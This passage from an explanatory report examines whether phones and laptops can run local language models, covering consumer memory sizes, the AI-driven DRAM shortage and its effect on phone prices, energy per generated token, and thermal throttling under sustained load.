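Anyone can quantize the cache of an existing model by changing a setting, if the software supports it, but sharing is part of a model's design, so its developers have to choose it before training.

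### How much memory people own

The average phone sold in December 2025 had 8.4 GB of memory, up from 7.4 GB a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Smartphone Average DRAM Hits Record 8.4GB in 2025*. Phones that cost $600 or more averaged about 11 GB. Apple's average rose by 2.2 GB in a year to almost 10 GB, mainly because the iPhone 17 Pro moved to 12 GB. Huawei's average was 12 GB.

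We can't tell much from an average about how many people have enough memory for a particular model, but we can use it to work out an upper limit. If no phone had less than 4 GB, at most 55% of the phones sold that month could have had 12 GB or more, and only if all the others had exactly 4 GB. Many phones have 6 or 8 GB, so the real share must be well below 55%.

Phones in use probably have less memory than new ones, because many were made when the average was lower. A typical one therefore has 8 GB or less and, by the budget above, can run a dense model of at most about 6 billion parameters. A 6 GB phone would have room for about 2 billion.

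How quickly this changes depends on how long people keep their phones. IDC, another market research firm, reports in *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) that many buyers are keeping their phones longer as prices rise. A year earlier, IDC (2025) had expected this mostly in countries where rising costs reduce purchasing power, and had expected buyers in richer markets to pay in instalments. Counterpoint Research predicts in *Smartphone Shipments in 2026 to See Sharpest Decline on Record* (2026) that replacement habits will stay different until the end of the decade.

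Manufacturers shipped 1.27 billion phones in 2025, and IDC expects them to ship 953 million in 2027 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). If shipments stayed at that level and the number of phones in use did not change, people would have to keep each phone a third longer on average, for example four years instead of three.

The evidence for computers comes from two groups of users who are not typical. One is users of the Firefox web browser, which collects data on their machines. In July 2026, about 11% of Firefox's desktop users had 4 GB of working memory and a quarter had a processor with two cores, according to *A Browser's Perspective*, a set of slides on that data. A computer with 4 GB cannot run a useful language model alongside its operating system.

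Gamers have far more memory. Overclock3D's *32GB is quickly becoming the new standard for PC gamers* reports a survey of people who use Steam, the largest store for PC games. In August 2025, about 42% of them had 16 GB and more than 36% had 32 GB. Most laptop owners probably fall between the Firefox users with 4 GB and the gamers with 32 GB, but neither survey can show where.

### Why data centres and phones compete for memory

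Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make most DRAM, the chips used as working memory. They make the chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers, and each wafer can become memory for phones, PCs or servers. When data centres pay more, the companies use more wafers for server memory and fewer for phones and PCs.

AI processors in data centres use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of many stacked chips and takes up more wafer area per gigabyte than phone memory. Making a gigabyte of HBM therefore reduces the supply of ordinary memory by more than a gigabyte. Data centres also need ordinary server memory, and demand for that has grown as cloud companies add general-purpose servers to run AI agents, according to 蘇 (2026), *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, a Taiwanese news report on forecasts by the market research firm TrendForce.

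Cheap phones face an additional problem because DRAM makers are phasing out LPDDR4, an older generation of memory that phones without 5G depend on, according to Counterpoint Research's *Smartphone OEMs Migrating to Older Budget SoCs*. Phone makers cannot simply switch to newer memory, because a phone's processor determines which generation it can use.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that memory and flash make up 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and will make up 68% in 2027. TrendForce also expects their total capital spending to grow by 50% in 2027, so their spending on memory and flash would more than double that year. Much of that increase would come from higher prices rather than more chips.

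IDC estimates that AI customers have already reserved about half of the available production capacity for memory and flash through long-term agreements and orders (Maruccia, 2026, *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005*). Phone and PC makers have to compete for the rest.

Memory prices rose sharply as a result. IDC put the increase in memory costs at about 350% in the year to October 2026, so phone makers were paying about four and a half times as much as a year earlier. Earlier quarterly rises had been 50 to 100%. The rise slowed to just over 10% in the third quarter of 2026, and TrendForce forecast 10 to 15% for ordinary DRAM in the fourth, as 蘇 reports.

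### What the shortage did to cheap phones

Memory's share of component costs is highest in cheap phones. In phones under $400, memory and flash together made up 59% of component costs in the first quarter of 2026, up from 32% two quarters earlier, according to figures from the research firm Omdia reported in *Thanks, AI companies* (Rao, 2026). In phones under $99, the share was more than 64%, according to Omdia's *Global smartphones priced below $400 will decline by 22%*.

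If the other parts cost the same as before, the rise in memory's share of component cost from 32% to 59% means that the cost of memory tripled and the total cost of the components rose by about two thirds. Manufacturers saved money on screens, sensors and radio parts, so the cost of memory probably rose by somewhat less. The estimate is still close to a separate forecast by Counterpoint. Convergence Now's *Smartphone Market Faces Historic 12% Drop in 2026 as Memory Prices Triple* reports the forecast, which put the price of phone memory in the second quarter of 2026 at nearly three times its price in the third quarter of 2025.

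Makers of expensive phones can absorb the increase more easily. Counterpoint estimates that memory made up just over 10% of the iPhone 17 Pro Max's component cost in 2025. Omdia says makers of phones priced above $600 can also save money by using last year's processor, which costs 30 to 40% less.

Phone shipments fell by 22% in the third quarter of 2026, the largest drop IDC has recorded for any quarter. Manufacturers shipped 173 million phones under $100 in 2025, according to IDC's *Smartphone Market Insights* (2026), but by the second quarter of 2026 shipments of these phones had already fallen by almost 60% from a year earlier.

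| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All phones | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Phones under $200 | 533 million | 285 million | 180 million |
| PCs | 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |
| Average phone price | $455 | $585 | $682 |

These are IDC's figures from December 2026, as Maruccia and Gangwar report them. Some of the 2025 and 2026 figures were calculated from the percentage changes in their reports. The 2026 figures include a forecast for the last weeks of the year.

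Phones under $200 made up 42% of shipments in 2025 and would make up 19% in 2027. Because the cheapest phones have the least memory, this shift would raise the average memory of new phones even if no model gained any. Shipments of phones at $200 or more would rise only slightly, from about 734 million to 773 million, and some of the 773 million would be phones that used to cost $180. A higher average in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that more people can run a local model.

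### Whether makers cut memory, held it or raised prices

Phone makers often responded to the memory shortage differently on different models. Counterpoint found in early 2026 that most flagship phones had the same amount of memory as in 2025 and only the most expensive versions got much more, while some entry-level phones had less than before. By November, the firm was describing reduced memory, higher prices and the withdrawal of low-margin models as general responses to the shortage, according to IANS's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026).

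The iPhone 18 Pro has 12 GB of memory, the same as the iPhone 17 Pro, so the same sizes of local model fit as in 2025. Phones will do more with local models only if models of those sizes improve. *RAMageddon puts pressure on smartphone prices* (Gibson, 2026) cites a GlobalData study that found Apple, Google and Samsung all raised the prices of their premium phones by roughly $100. These higher prices also delay upgrades to 12 GB for people with older phones.

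Google raised prices and cut memory with the Pixel 11 Pro models, which start at 12 GB instead of their predecessors' 16 GB. By the budget above, the 12 GB phone can hold 27,000 tokens of text with the example model, down from 57,000. The largest dense model it can hold falls from 22 billion parameters to 14 billion. A developer who wants an app to work on every recent Pixel Pro has to design it for the newer phone's smaller memory.

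Among cheap phones, the effect on local models is smaller than the fall in sales suggests. An earlier forecast in PhoneArena's *Are mid-range phones about to drop from 12 GB to 8 GB* was that low-end phones would return to 4 GB and mid-range phones would settle at 8 GB. A 4 GB phone cannot run a language model of any useful size, but neither could many of the phones it would replace. Mid-range phones matter more because the example fits in 12 GB but not in 8 GB.

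Withdrawing a phone model has less predictable results, because some buyers will pay more for a phone with more memory, others will buy a used phone, and many will keep the one they have.

Laptops have held up better so far. The new MacBook Pro still starts at 16 GB, and in December 2026 some shops sold 16 GB laptops for less than $500, according to Gangwar. IDC warned that the holiday season might be the last chance to buy a mainstream laptop at such a price, and expects PC prices to rise by 15.7% in 2027. TrendForce says the supply of PC memory may shrink in 2027 because manufacturers are moving capacity to servers.

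### Where analysts expect prices to go in 2027

Most analysts expect memory prices to keep rising in 2027, but much more slowly than in 2026. TrendForce forecasts rises of 5 to 10% in the first quarter, 3 to 8% in the second and 0 to 5% in each of the last two (EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026). Together, these would leave ordinary DRAM 8 to 31% more expensive at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilize around mid-2027.

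Stable memory prices would not bring back the phones of 2025, because prices would still be several times the old level. TrendForce expects DRAM contract prices to start falling only in the first quarter of 2028, the Japanese site すまほん!! reports in *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026). IDC expects some relief in the second half of 2028, when manufacturers expand their capacity, but thinks AI and server customers will get much of the new supply first. Samsung expects supply to stay tight through 2028, according to Gibson, and Micron does not expect to begin production at its first New York factory until 2030.

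Phone makers may also be unable to get all the chips they want, even as price growth slows. Industry sources told Han (2026, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*) that they expect supply from the leading manufacturers to fall by 30 to 50% over the next two to three quarters, which would widen the shortage in 2027. Han's report is from late October, a month before TrendForce lowered its revenue forecast for the industry. The market is changing fast, so the two may partly reflect different conditions.

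IDC has also revised its forecast for phone shipments in 2026. In the middle of that year it expected a fall of 13.9%, which it changed to 16.7% in late summer and 14% by December. For 2027, IDC expects a further fall of 12.6% and Counterpoint expects a fall of 6%, a difference of roughly 70 million phones.

For flash storage, by contrast, TrendForce expects a surplus in 2027, with contract prices flat or up to 5% lower in the first quarter and falling from the second, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026). Phones may therefore gain room to store several models before they gain the working memory to run a larger one.

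## How much battery does an answer use?

The 8-billion-parameter example model uses about half a joule to write each token on a phone. The 200-token email reply takes about 100 joules, or 0.15% of a 5,000 milliamp-hour battery, and a full charge holds enough energy for about 140,000 tokens. The actual energy use could be nearly twice as high or half as high, depending on the phone, the processor and the software.

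### The energy to move a bit

A phone running a model uses energy to move the parameters from working memory to the processor, to multiply them, and to keep everything else running, including the screen, the operating system and idle parts of the chip.

Moving the parameters takes far more energy than multiplying them. To send a bit from one chip to another, the phone has to charge or discharge a wire, and the wires between chips are much longer than those inside a chip. The example model moves 4 GB, or 32 billion bits, for each token. At 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit, that takes 0.16 joules.

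Published figures for low-power memory vary, partly because they count different things. Ortega, Falevoz and Ayrignac (2024), in *PIM-AI*, assume 10 picojoules per bit for a phone with LPDDR5X memory, about 5 for the circuits at the processor's end and 5 for those at the memory's end. They work for UPMEM, which designs memory chips with built-in processors, and a high figure for ordinary memory makes its product look better. Micron's *Low-Power (LP) Memory in the Data Center* gives 19.9 watts for LPDDR5X in a server that is moving 293 GB per second, or 8.5 picojoules per bit. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Any-Rate*, use 3.7 picojoules per bit for LPDDR without naming the generation. At these figures, moving the example's parameters takes 0.12 to 0.32 joules per token.

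Some accounts still use much higher figures. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for a 64-bit memory access, or 20 to 40 per bit, but these values describe chips from about fifteen years ago. At those values, memory alone would use 0.65 to 1.3 joules per token in the example, more than most current phone chips use in total.

The arithmetic adds very little to the energy used. Ortega and colleagues assume 0.4 picojoules per operation for a phone's NPU, so the 16 billion operations for one token take about 0.006 joules, or 2% of their figure for memory. Lee and colleagues put the arithmetic's share at no more than 0.2%, using the efficiency of a specialized accelerator chip. Their formula gives 0.144 joules per token for Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits. All of these figures are calculated, not measured.

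Memory traffic accounts for most of the energy, so each new token uses more energy in a long conversation. With 32,768 tokens in the KV cache, the example model moves 8.3 GB per token instead of 4 GB, and the energy for memory rises from 0.16 to 0.33 joules per token.

### What phones use in practice

Energy per token is the power draw divided by the number of tokens generated per second. A phone that draws 6 watts and generates 12 tokens per second uses half a joule per token.

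Cai and colleagues read the energy counters built into the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 in two phones, the Xiaomi 17 and the OnePlus 15, with the screens off. Writing with Qwen 2.5 7B, which is slightly smaller than the example, took between 0.31 and 0.88 joules per token across 16 combinations of phone, processor and software, with a median of 0.45. The table shows some of the results for the OnePlus 15, with the same software as in the earlier speed table. The last column gives the total energy to read a 1,000-token email and write a 200-token reply.

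| Model | Processor | Reading (J per token) | Writing (J per token) | Email and reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | CPU | 0.015 | 0.097 | 34 J |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | GPU | 0.011 | 0.14 | 39 J |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | NPU | 0.006 | 0.32 | 70 J |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | CPU | 0.079 | 0.44 | 167 J |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | GPU | 0.065 | 0.57 | 179 J |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | NPU | 0.007 | 0.40 | 87 J |

Reading a token uses much less energy than writing one, because the phone fetches the parameters once for a whole batch of input tokens. With the 7B model, the NPU uses 7 joules to read the email, while the CPU uses 79, almost as much as it then uses to write the reply. With the 1.5B model, however, the NPU uses about three times as much energy as the CPU to write the reply, and it is the worst choice for the whole task.

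Writing has been measured to use two to five times the 0.16 joules that moving the parameters should take. Some of the extra energy goes to coordination. When the NPU runs the model, the CPU can account for up to 30% of the energy because it keeps checking whether the NPU has finished. The NPU also stays powered between its many small jobs.

The counters cover only the main chip. Working memory is a separate chip, so they probably leave out its energy use, about 0.15 joules per token at 5 picojoules per bit. Keeping the rest of the phone awake at 0.8 watts would add another 0.06 joules per token at 12.5 tokens per second. Adding both to the median figure for the main chip gives about 0.65 joules per token. Better software settings can roughly halve the main chip's share, which would bring the total to just over 0.4. Half a joule is a round figure between these two totals.

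### A check against the battery gauge

Tummalapalli and colleagues ran Qwen 2.5 1.5B on a Galaxy S24 Ultra with the screen off and took the power draw from the phone's battery readings. They report 0.146 joules per token. At that rate, their 20 answers of 646 tokens each would have used less than 3% of the battery, but the phone's battery gauge fell by 7%.

The missing energy went into reading the prompt, which the 146 millijoules don't include. The phone spent about 91 seconds on the 258-token prompt and 60 seconds on the answer. At the average draw of 1.59 watts, that comes to 240 joules per answer, or 4,800 for all 20. *Glimpse* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists a 19 watt-hour battery for a phone with the same chip, so the 20 answers would use 7% of a full charge.

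The phone used about 0.37 joules for every token it wrote, two and a half times the reported figure. Reported figures in joules per token can therefore leave out more than half of the energy an answer uses. The phone read the prompt very slowly because the software split it into small pieces to keep the phone cool.

In the same study, an iPhone 16 Pro running the 1.5B model lost 5% of its charge over 20 answers of 819 tokens each, which implies about 330,000 tokens per full charge. This estimate is rough because it depends on a single small change in the battery percentage.

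### What a tenth of the battery buys

Few people would drain their phone to run a language model, so a tenth of the charge is a more realistic daily budget. A 5,000 milliamp-hour battery at 3.85 volts holds 19.25 watt-hours, or about 69,000 joules. The table shows how many tokens a tenth of the charge in various batteries can produce. The middle column uses half a joule per token, and the columns on either side use the lowest and highest chip measurements for a 7B model, rounded.

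| Device | Battery | At 0.3 J per token | At 0.5 J per token | At 0.9 J per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone with Apple's A17 Pro | 12.7 Wh | 15,000 | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| iPhone 18 Pro | 15.6 Wh | 19,000 | 11,000 | 6,000 |
| Phone with 5,000 mAh | 19.25 Wh | 23,000 | 14,000 | 8,000 |
| 13-inch MacBook Air | 53.8 Wh | 65,000 | 39,000 | 22,000 |
| 16-inch MacBook Pro | 99.6 Wh | 120,000 | 72,000 | 40,000 |

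A tenth of the charge on the 5,000 milliamp-hour phone is enough to generate 14,000 tokens, or about 10,000 words. The same charge is enough for about 65 email replies if the NPU reads the emails, or about 39 if the CPU does. Ordinary use of a local assistant would therefore easily fit within a tenth of the charge.

Models that reason at length before they answer use more energy. If the model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning for one question, it uses 2,500 joules, or 3.6% of the battery, so three such questions would use up the day's budget. Software agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, also build up long texts, and Fang and colleagues note that one session often exceeds tens of thousands of tokens. At 32,768 tokens, the larger cache would raise the energy used for each new token from 0.5 to about 0.67 joules, so the same budget would cover a quarter fewer tokens.

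A phone that generates 12.5 tokens per second at half a joule per token draws about 6 watts. Generating text continuously would use a tenth of its charge in 18 minutes and all of it in about three hours, if the phone could stay cool enough to keep going.

A laptop battery holds three to five times as much energy as a phone battery, and a laptop uses about as much energy to move each bit, so it can generate several times as much text on a charge. Its larger screen uses more power, but a faster laptop keeps the screen on for less time per token. The laptop rows are calculated, and the only laptop measurement available comes from a very different machine.

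### The laptop and the Raspberry Pi

Tummalapalli and colleagues measured 297 millijoules per token on an Acer gaming laptop running a 1.5B model, and 270 on a Raspberry Pi with an added NPU running the same model. The two devices seem about equally efficient, although the laptop is 19 times as fast. The researchers warn that the two measurements differ in scope, and a check of the numbers shows two further problems.

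The study defines energy per token as average power multiplied by writing time and divided by the number of tokens written. For the laptop, 34.1 watts × 13.7 seconds ÷ 1,789 tokens gives 261 millijoules per token. Adding the 2 seconds the laptop spent reading the prompt (prefill) gives 299, so the published laptop figure seems to include prefill, unlike the Pi's.

The Pi's power figure also looks too low. The study reports an average of 1.87 watts while the Pi was generating text, but its hardware list gives about 3.5 watts for the same system when idle. A computer should not use less power generating text than idling, so the sensor may have missed part of the supply. The NPU draws its power through the connector that links it to the Pi, and according to the study, this supply had no sensor of its own. At 3.5 watts, the Pi would use about 0.5 joules per token before counting any extra power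 for the model.

The laptop's figure also understates the total because it covers only the GPU, and the rest of the machine draws about 13 watts even when idle. The battery fell from 100% to 88% over 20 answers, or about 36,000 tokens. The study does not give the battery's capacity, but if it is the same as the MacBook Air's, the laptop used about 0.65 joules per token, more than twice the figure for the GPU alone.

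The paper estimates that continuous use would drain a typical laptop battery in two to three hours, but its own test suggests a shorter time. The 20 answers, with a one-second pause after each, took under six minutes, and at 12% per six minutes a full charge would last about 50 minutes. Some of the drain may have happened during the warm-up, in which case the battery would last longer, but gaming laptops are still a poor choice for long sessions away from a socket.

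### Running more slowly to save energy

Phones and laptops use a program called a governor to set the frequency of each processor and of the memory. A governor usually raises the frequency when the load is heavy, as it is, steadily, when a language model runs. Higher frequencies need higher voltages, and power rises with the square of the voltage, so running near top speed takes disproportionately more power. The extra speed is often useless, since people read at about 4.8 tokens per second on average and listen at 3.3.

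In *EnerInfer*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Huawei and two universities tested devices that by default ran the NPU and memory at maximum frequency while writing. In a phone app that polishes text, lower frequencies cut the power of these two parts by 44%, and the phone still wrote more than 10 tokens per second. Because the answer took longer, the energy used per token fell by less, about 28% (38% more tokens per joule).

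Running a chip at the lowest frequency that is fast enough can use more energy per token than running it at full speed. With two small models on a laptop, the slowest settings that reached 5 tokens per second produced 12% and 16% fewer tokens per joule than full speed. This is probably because some parts of the chip draw power even when idle, and a slower answer keeps them on longer.

The best frequencies also differ between models, so EnerInfer predicts them. The team measured 300 untrained models of different shapes on each type of device and used the results to train a predictor of speed and power. When a new model loads, the software estimates its efficiency at every setting and picks the most efficient one that meets a target speed. If the model falls short of the target, the software moves to a faster setting. It leaves prefill at full speed to keep the wait for the first word short.

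With a target of 5 tokens per second, EnerInfer produced 50 to 65% more tokens per joule on a high-end phone, according to the summary of its results, and 10 to 15% more on the laptop. These figures count only the energy used by the NPU and memory. For the whole device, with the screen on and an app running, it saved 4.2% to 11% of the energy.

The whole-device savings are small because writing the answer took only about half the time of each task, while the screen, CPU and GPU drew power throughout. Prefill took about 3% of the time, and the device spent the rest displaying the answer. In the text-polishing test, the phone used about 1.4 times as much power with the local model as with one in a data centre, so most of the power went to parts that the phone needs in either case.

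The example model runs at about 12.5 tokens per second, so it has less speed to spare than the small models in these tests. A slowdown of about 23%, as in the text-polishing test, would reduce it to about 9.6 tokens per second, which is below the target of 10 but still twice the average reading speed.

### Settings that waste energy

Cai and colleagues found larger savings from changing the settings that control how the CPU and NPU work together. Two popular programs, GENIE and MLLM, let the CPU wait up to 10 milliseconds between checks on whether the NPU has finished a job. Checking every 5 to 20 millionths of a second cut the energy per token by 31 to 38%, mainly because the NPU spent less time switched on but idle. Changing how the NPU goes to sleep between jobs saved 45 to 51% with almost no loss of speed. Lowering the CPU's frequency while the NPU did the work saved up to 40%.

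These savings overlap, because all three settings reduce the same waste. Combined, the settings cut the energy for both reading and writing by 53%. Reading speed stayed the same, but writing was 14% slower. For three standard sets of tasks, the researchers estimated savings of 52.9 to 53.2% by multiplying the number of tokens in each set by the measured energy per token.

Rounding the model's intermediate values to 16-bit integers also cut the NPU's energy use by 54 to 67% in tests with two Llama models, but it makes the model's predictions worse. The 7B NPU results in the table above already include this saving.

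Frequency alone can matter as much. Lowering the CPU frequency for Llama 3.2 1B halved the energy per token and made the model about 13% slower. Another reduction made it 20% slower and raised the energy by 14%, so a governor cannot minimize energy just by choosing the lowest frequency that is fast enough. Each of four NPU tests covered 144 combinations of processor and memory-path settings. In 96% of cases, another combination improved speed or energy without worsening the other.

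Governors can also set the frequency too low. Tummalapalli and colleagues cite a study of phone governors in which Android's energy-saving scheduler ran the CPU too slowly during language-model work, making the model slower and less efficient. This may happen when the CPU is mostly handing out work to the GPU. The CPU then looks lightly loaded, but any delay in its instructions leaves the GPU idle. In Cai and colleagues' GPU tests, a moderate CPU frequency made the model 13% faster than the default setting and halved the energy used.

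One proposed remedy is a single governor for the CPU, GPU and memory. Zhang and colleagues designed one, but Zou and colleagues object that it requires measuring each model in advance, which phone makers cannot do for every model people download. EnerInfer's predictor avoids this, but it needs about a day of measurements on each new type of device.

The 53% saving from better settings and EnerInfer's 11% are compatible because the first covers the main chip while the model is running with the screen off, and the second covers the whole device, including the time when the user is reading. Better settings would save little battery for someone who asks a few questions a day, but they could nearly double the amount of text produced on one charge during a long background task with the screen off.

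## How long can a device keep going before it gets too hot?

A phone can run the 8-billion-parameter example at full speed for about five minutes before its case becomes uncomfortably warm. After that, it can continue at half to two thirds of that speed until the battery runs out. The 200-token email reply takes 16 seconds, so most short requests finish long before heat slows the phone.

### The heat budget

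A phone without a fan can lose heat only through its surface. The chip can run at more than 80°C, but the case has to stay much cooler because people hold it. *How Much of Wireless Rate Can Smartphones Support in 5G Networks?* (2018) sets the limit at 45°C, above which a hot spot can burn skin. Zou and colleagues use a comfort limit of 42°C.

A phone's size largely determines how much heat it can give off. If heat spreads evenly over the case, the maximum sustained power depends on the case's surface area and how well it radiates heat, according to *Package Thermal Challenges Due to Changing Mobile System Form Factors* (2018). Real phones get hottest directly above the chip. That spot reaches its temperature limit first, so they can give off less heat than a phone of the same size that spreads heat evenly.

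Engineers calculate the warming with the mathematics of an electrical circuit. Power corresponds to current, and the temperature difference between the case and the air corresponds to voltage. Thermal resistance is the number of degrees by which each watt warms the case:

final case temperature = room temperature + power × thermal resistance

Pu and Wu (2023), in *Investigating Skin Temperature-Based Overheating in mmWave Smartphones*, found that the case of a Google Pixel 5, a phone from 2020, gets 5°C hotter than the air for each watt of heat the phone produces. They were studying heat from the 5G radio, but this figure depends little on which part produces the heat. In a room at 25°C, the case can warm by 17°C before it reaches 42°C, so the phone can sustain 17 ÷ 5 = 3.4 watts. With a limit of 45°C, it can sustain 4 watts. A reader's comment on Siemens' *Touch Temperature*, an article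 about simulated heat flow in a handheld device, gives almost the same figure, 3.9 watts.

This budget covers the whole phone, including the screen, and shrinks in hot weather. At 35°C, the Pixel could sustain only 1.4 watts before its case reached 42°C.

### Bursts and sustained power

The case takes several minutes to warm up, so a phone can exceed its budget for a while:

case temperature = room temperature + power × thermal resistance × (1 − e^(−time ÷ time constant))

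The time constant is how long the case takes to complete 63% of its warming. It is longer for heavier devices, which need more energy to warm by one degree. *Draining our Glass* (2014) applied this law to Google Glass, a computer worn like spectacles, and found that its surface completed 90% of its warming in 10 minutes. That implies a time constant of a little over four minutes.

Six minutes is a reasonable estimate for a phone. Xiao and colleagues ran a model 20 times in a row on a Xiaomi phone, which warmed from about 34°C to more than 40°C in 500 seconds and settled near 42°C. The table assumes six minutes, the Pixel's thermal resistance and a 25°C room.

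| Power | Final case temperature if the phone never slowed down | Time to reach 42°C |
|---|---|---|
| 3 W | 40°C | Never |
| 4 W | 45°C | 11 minutes |
| 6 W | 55°C | 5 minutes |
| 10 W | 75°C | 2.5 minutes |

A real phone would slow its processor long before it reached 75°C. The formula's times are similar to those that Zou and colleagues measured. With the NPU and memory at full speed, their phone's case could pass 42°C in 100 seconds and 45°C in 200 seconds. The formula gives 150 and 184 seconds for a phone drawing 10 watts.

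A phone's chip can draw far more power than the phone can give off as heat. Wccftech's *New results show smartphone thermal capabilities have hit a wall* puts the peak power of the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 at 20 to 24 watts, and estimates that a phone can give off about 6 watts before it becomes uncomfortable to hold.

Once the phone reaches its limit, its speed depends on two numbers:

sustained speed = sustained power ÷ energy per token

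At half a joule per token, the example model draws about 6 watts, so it would reach the limit after five minutes, or about 3,800 tokens. If it were then held to 3.4 to 4 watts, it could write 7 to 8 tokens per second, which is faster than people read. The real speed might be somewhat higher, because lower clock frequencies usually reduce the energy per token.

### Laptops with and without fans

A fanless laptop has a much larger surface than a phone. A 13-inch MacBook Air measures about 30 by 21.5 cm. Its top has about three times the combined area of a Pixel 5's front and back, and its top and underside together have about six times that area. If each square centimetre gives off as much heat as on the Pixel, the laptop can sustain 11 watts through the top alone. It could sustain 22 watts if the underside shed heat equally well, but it will not do so on a desk.

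At half a joule per token, running the example model at its maximum speed on this laptop, 38 tokens per second, would take about 19 watts. Long answers could therefore heat the laptop enough to slow the model down. However, the laptop is much heavier than a phone, so it takes longer to warm up.

Fans carry heat away faster than still air can. *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat* (2026) describes a test in which an M5 MacBook Pro ran a computer-vision program nonstop for seven minutes. The laptop's GPU warmed by 2.8 to 3.3°C per watt. In the most thoroughly described run, it settled at 95.6°C, 41°C above idle, and did not throttle.

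These figures are for the chip, so they are not comparable with the Pixel's 5°C per watt, which is for the case. The GPU heated up with a time constant of 20 to 45 seconds, compared with minutes for a phone's case. A phone can therefore slow down within a minute because its chip is hot, while the case still feels cool.

### Twenty answers in a row

Tummalapalli and colleagues tested how speed changes when a device has no time to cool. They left each device for 10 minutes in a room at about 22°C, generated one warm-up answer and checked that the temperature was stable. Each device then generated the same long essay 20 times with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, pausing for one second after each. The software always picked the highest-scoring token, so every essay on a given device had the same length and any change in speed came from the device.

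| Device | Peak speed (tokens/s) | Settled speed (tokens/s) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 40.5 | 23.7 | 41.5% |
| Galaxy S24 Ultra | 12.2 | 10.4 | 15% |
| Gaming laptop (RTX 4050) | 138.9 | 131.7 (average) | 5% |

Most of the iPhone's slowdown came early. The paper's summary gives a loss of about 40% within three answers, but its discussion gives 27% by then and 41.5% by the end. From the third answer to the sixteenth, the phone's speed averaged 38% below the peak. The test took about 11 minutes, and the speed changed little after the fourth answer, roughly two minutes in.

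The S24 Ultra slowed more gently, but its screen was off and its software split the prompt into small pieces to limit heat. In earlier runs with less careful settings, the phone hit the minimum GPU frequency that Android enforces. Even in the gentler test, the twentieth answer was 22% slower than the phone's peak speed.

The S24 Ultra drew an average of only 1.6 watts, which by the formula would warm the case to about 30°C in a room at 22°C. The phone therefore probably did not slow down to protect its owner's hands. Android may have been responding to the GPU's temperature, which reached 68.5°C, or following a cautious schedule. The software was also slow, so the 15% loss is weak evidence of how the phone would perform with a program that used its chip fully.

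The laptop did not throttle, although its GPU warmed from 55 to 70°C. The 34-watt power cap in battery mode limited its speed before heat could.

Xiao and colleagues found that how much a device slows down also depends on who made its chip. On a phone with the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3, the frequency of the fastest CPU core had nearly halved by the ninth run. Devices with MediaTek or Huawei chips lost at most about 10% of their speed over 20 runs.

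### Longer tests on newer phones

Phones from 2025 and 2026 also lose about half their speed under continuous load.

Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, trained a model on an iPhone 17 Pro at full load for hours. Training speed started at 166 tokens per second and settled at 83 to 89. Half of the slowdown came within about six minutes, and the speed was close to its final level after 32 to 38 minutes. The exact speeds do not carry over to chat, because training keeps the GPU busier with arithmetic than writing answers does.

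In unplugged runs, training used 4.0 to 4.2 watts on top of the 0.26 watts the phone drew when idle with its screen on. The total of 4.3 to 4.5 watts is a direct measurement of the power a recent phone can sustain. It is somewhat higher than the Pixel's calculated budget, and a case that spreads heat more evenly would explain the difference.

After the phone stopped running the model, it regained half of its lost speed within four minutes and 95% within six. Apple's thermal indicator, the only temperature information that iPhone apps receive, took 26 minutes to return to normal. An app that waited for the indicator would wait about 20 minutes longer than necessary.

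Quick recovery suggests that an app could work in bursts and rest in between. Geyko and colleagues tried this on a hot phone, and every schedule did less work per hour than running continuously:

- a one-second pause after each training step cut the work by 8 to 9%
- a three-second pause cut it by 21 to 22%
- ten minutes of training followed by two minutes of rest cut it by 11 to 12%

A phone can give off only a certain amount of heat per hour, whether it works steadily or in bursts. After a pause, it runs at a higher frequency, which uses more energy for the same work, so it does less work for the same amount of heat.

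In *Millie 2*, Krause (2026) ran a language model on an iPhone 18 Pro for an hour without external cooling. The model has 177 billion parameters, of which it uses about 6.7 billion per token. It wrote 29,001 tokens at an average of 8.1 tokens per second, compared with 16.9 in a burst of 87 tokens. The hourly average includes time that the burst figure leaves out, such as reading prompts, so heat probably caused only part of the difference.

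The phone's battery fell from 75% to 40%. With a capacity of 15.6 watt-hours, that is an average power draw of about 5.5 watts, but the phone reports its charge in steps of 5%, so the true figure could be roughly 5 to 6 watts. The iPhone 18 Pro may therefore sustain about a watt more than the iPhone 17 Pro, although the two tests used different workloads.

Published speeds often come from cooled phones. Krause used a fan for some of the fastest results, Cai and colleagues cooled their phones before each test, and Tummalapalli and colleagues cite a study that kept its iPhones in an ice-cooled environment. Such tests are useful for comparing chips, but they overstate how fast a phone held in a warm hand can generate a long answer.

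### Whether NPUs keep their speed longer

Tests on iPhones suggest that an NPU starts out slower than a GPU but loses less of its speed over time. In *iPhone on-device LLM*, Majima ran Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, for 10 minutes on an iPhone 17 Pro using three programs.

| Program | Processor | Initial speed (tokens/s) | Speed after 10 minutes | Time to lose 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLX | GPU | 48 | 18 | 35 seconds |
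| LiteRT-LM | GPU | 56 | 27 | 40 seconds |
| Core ML | Neural Engine | 33 | 22 | 390 seconds |

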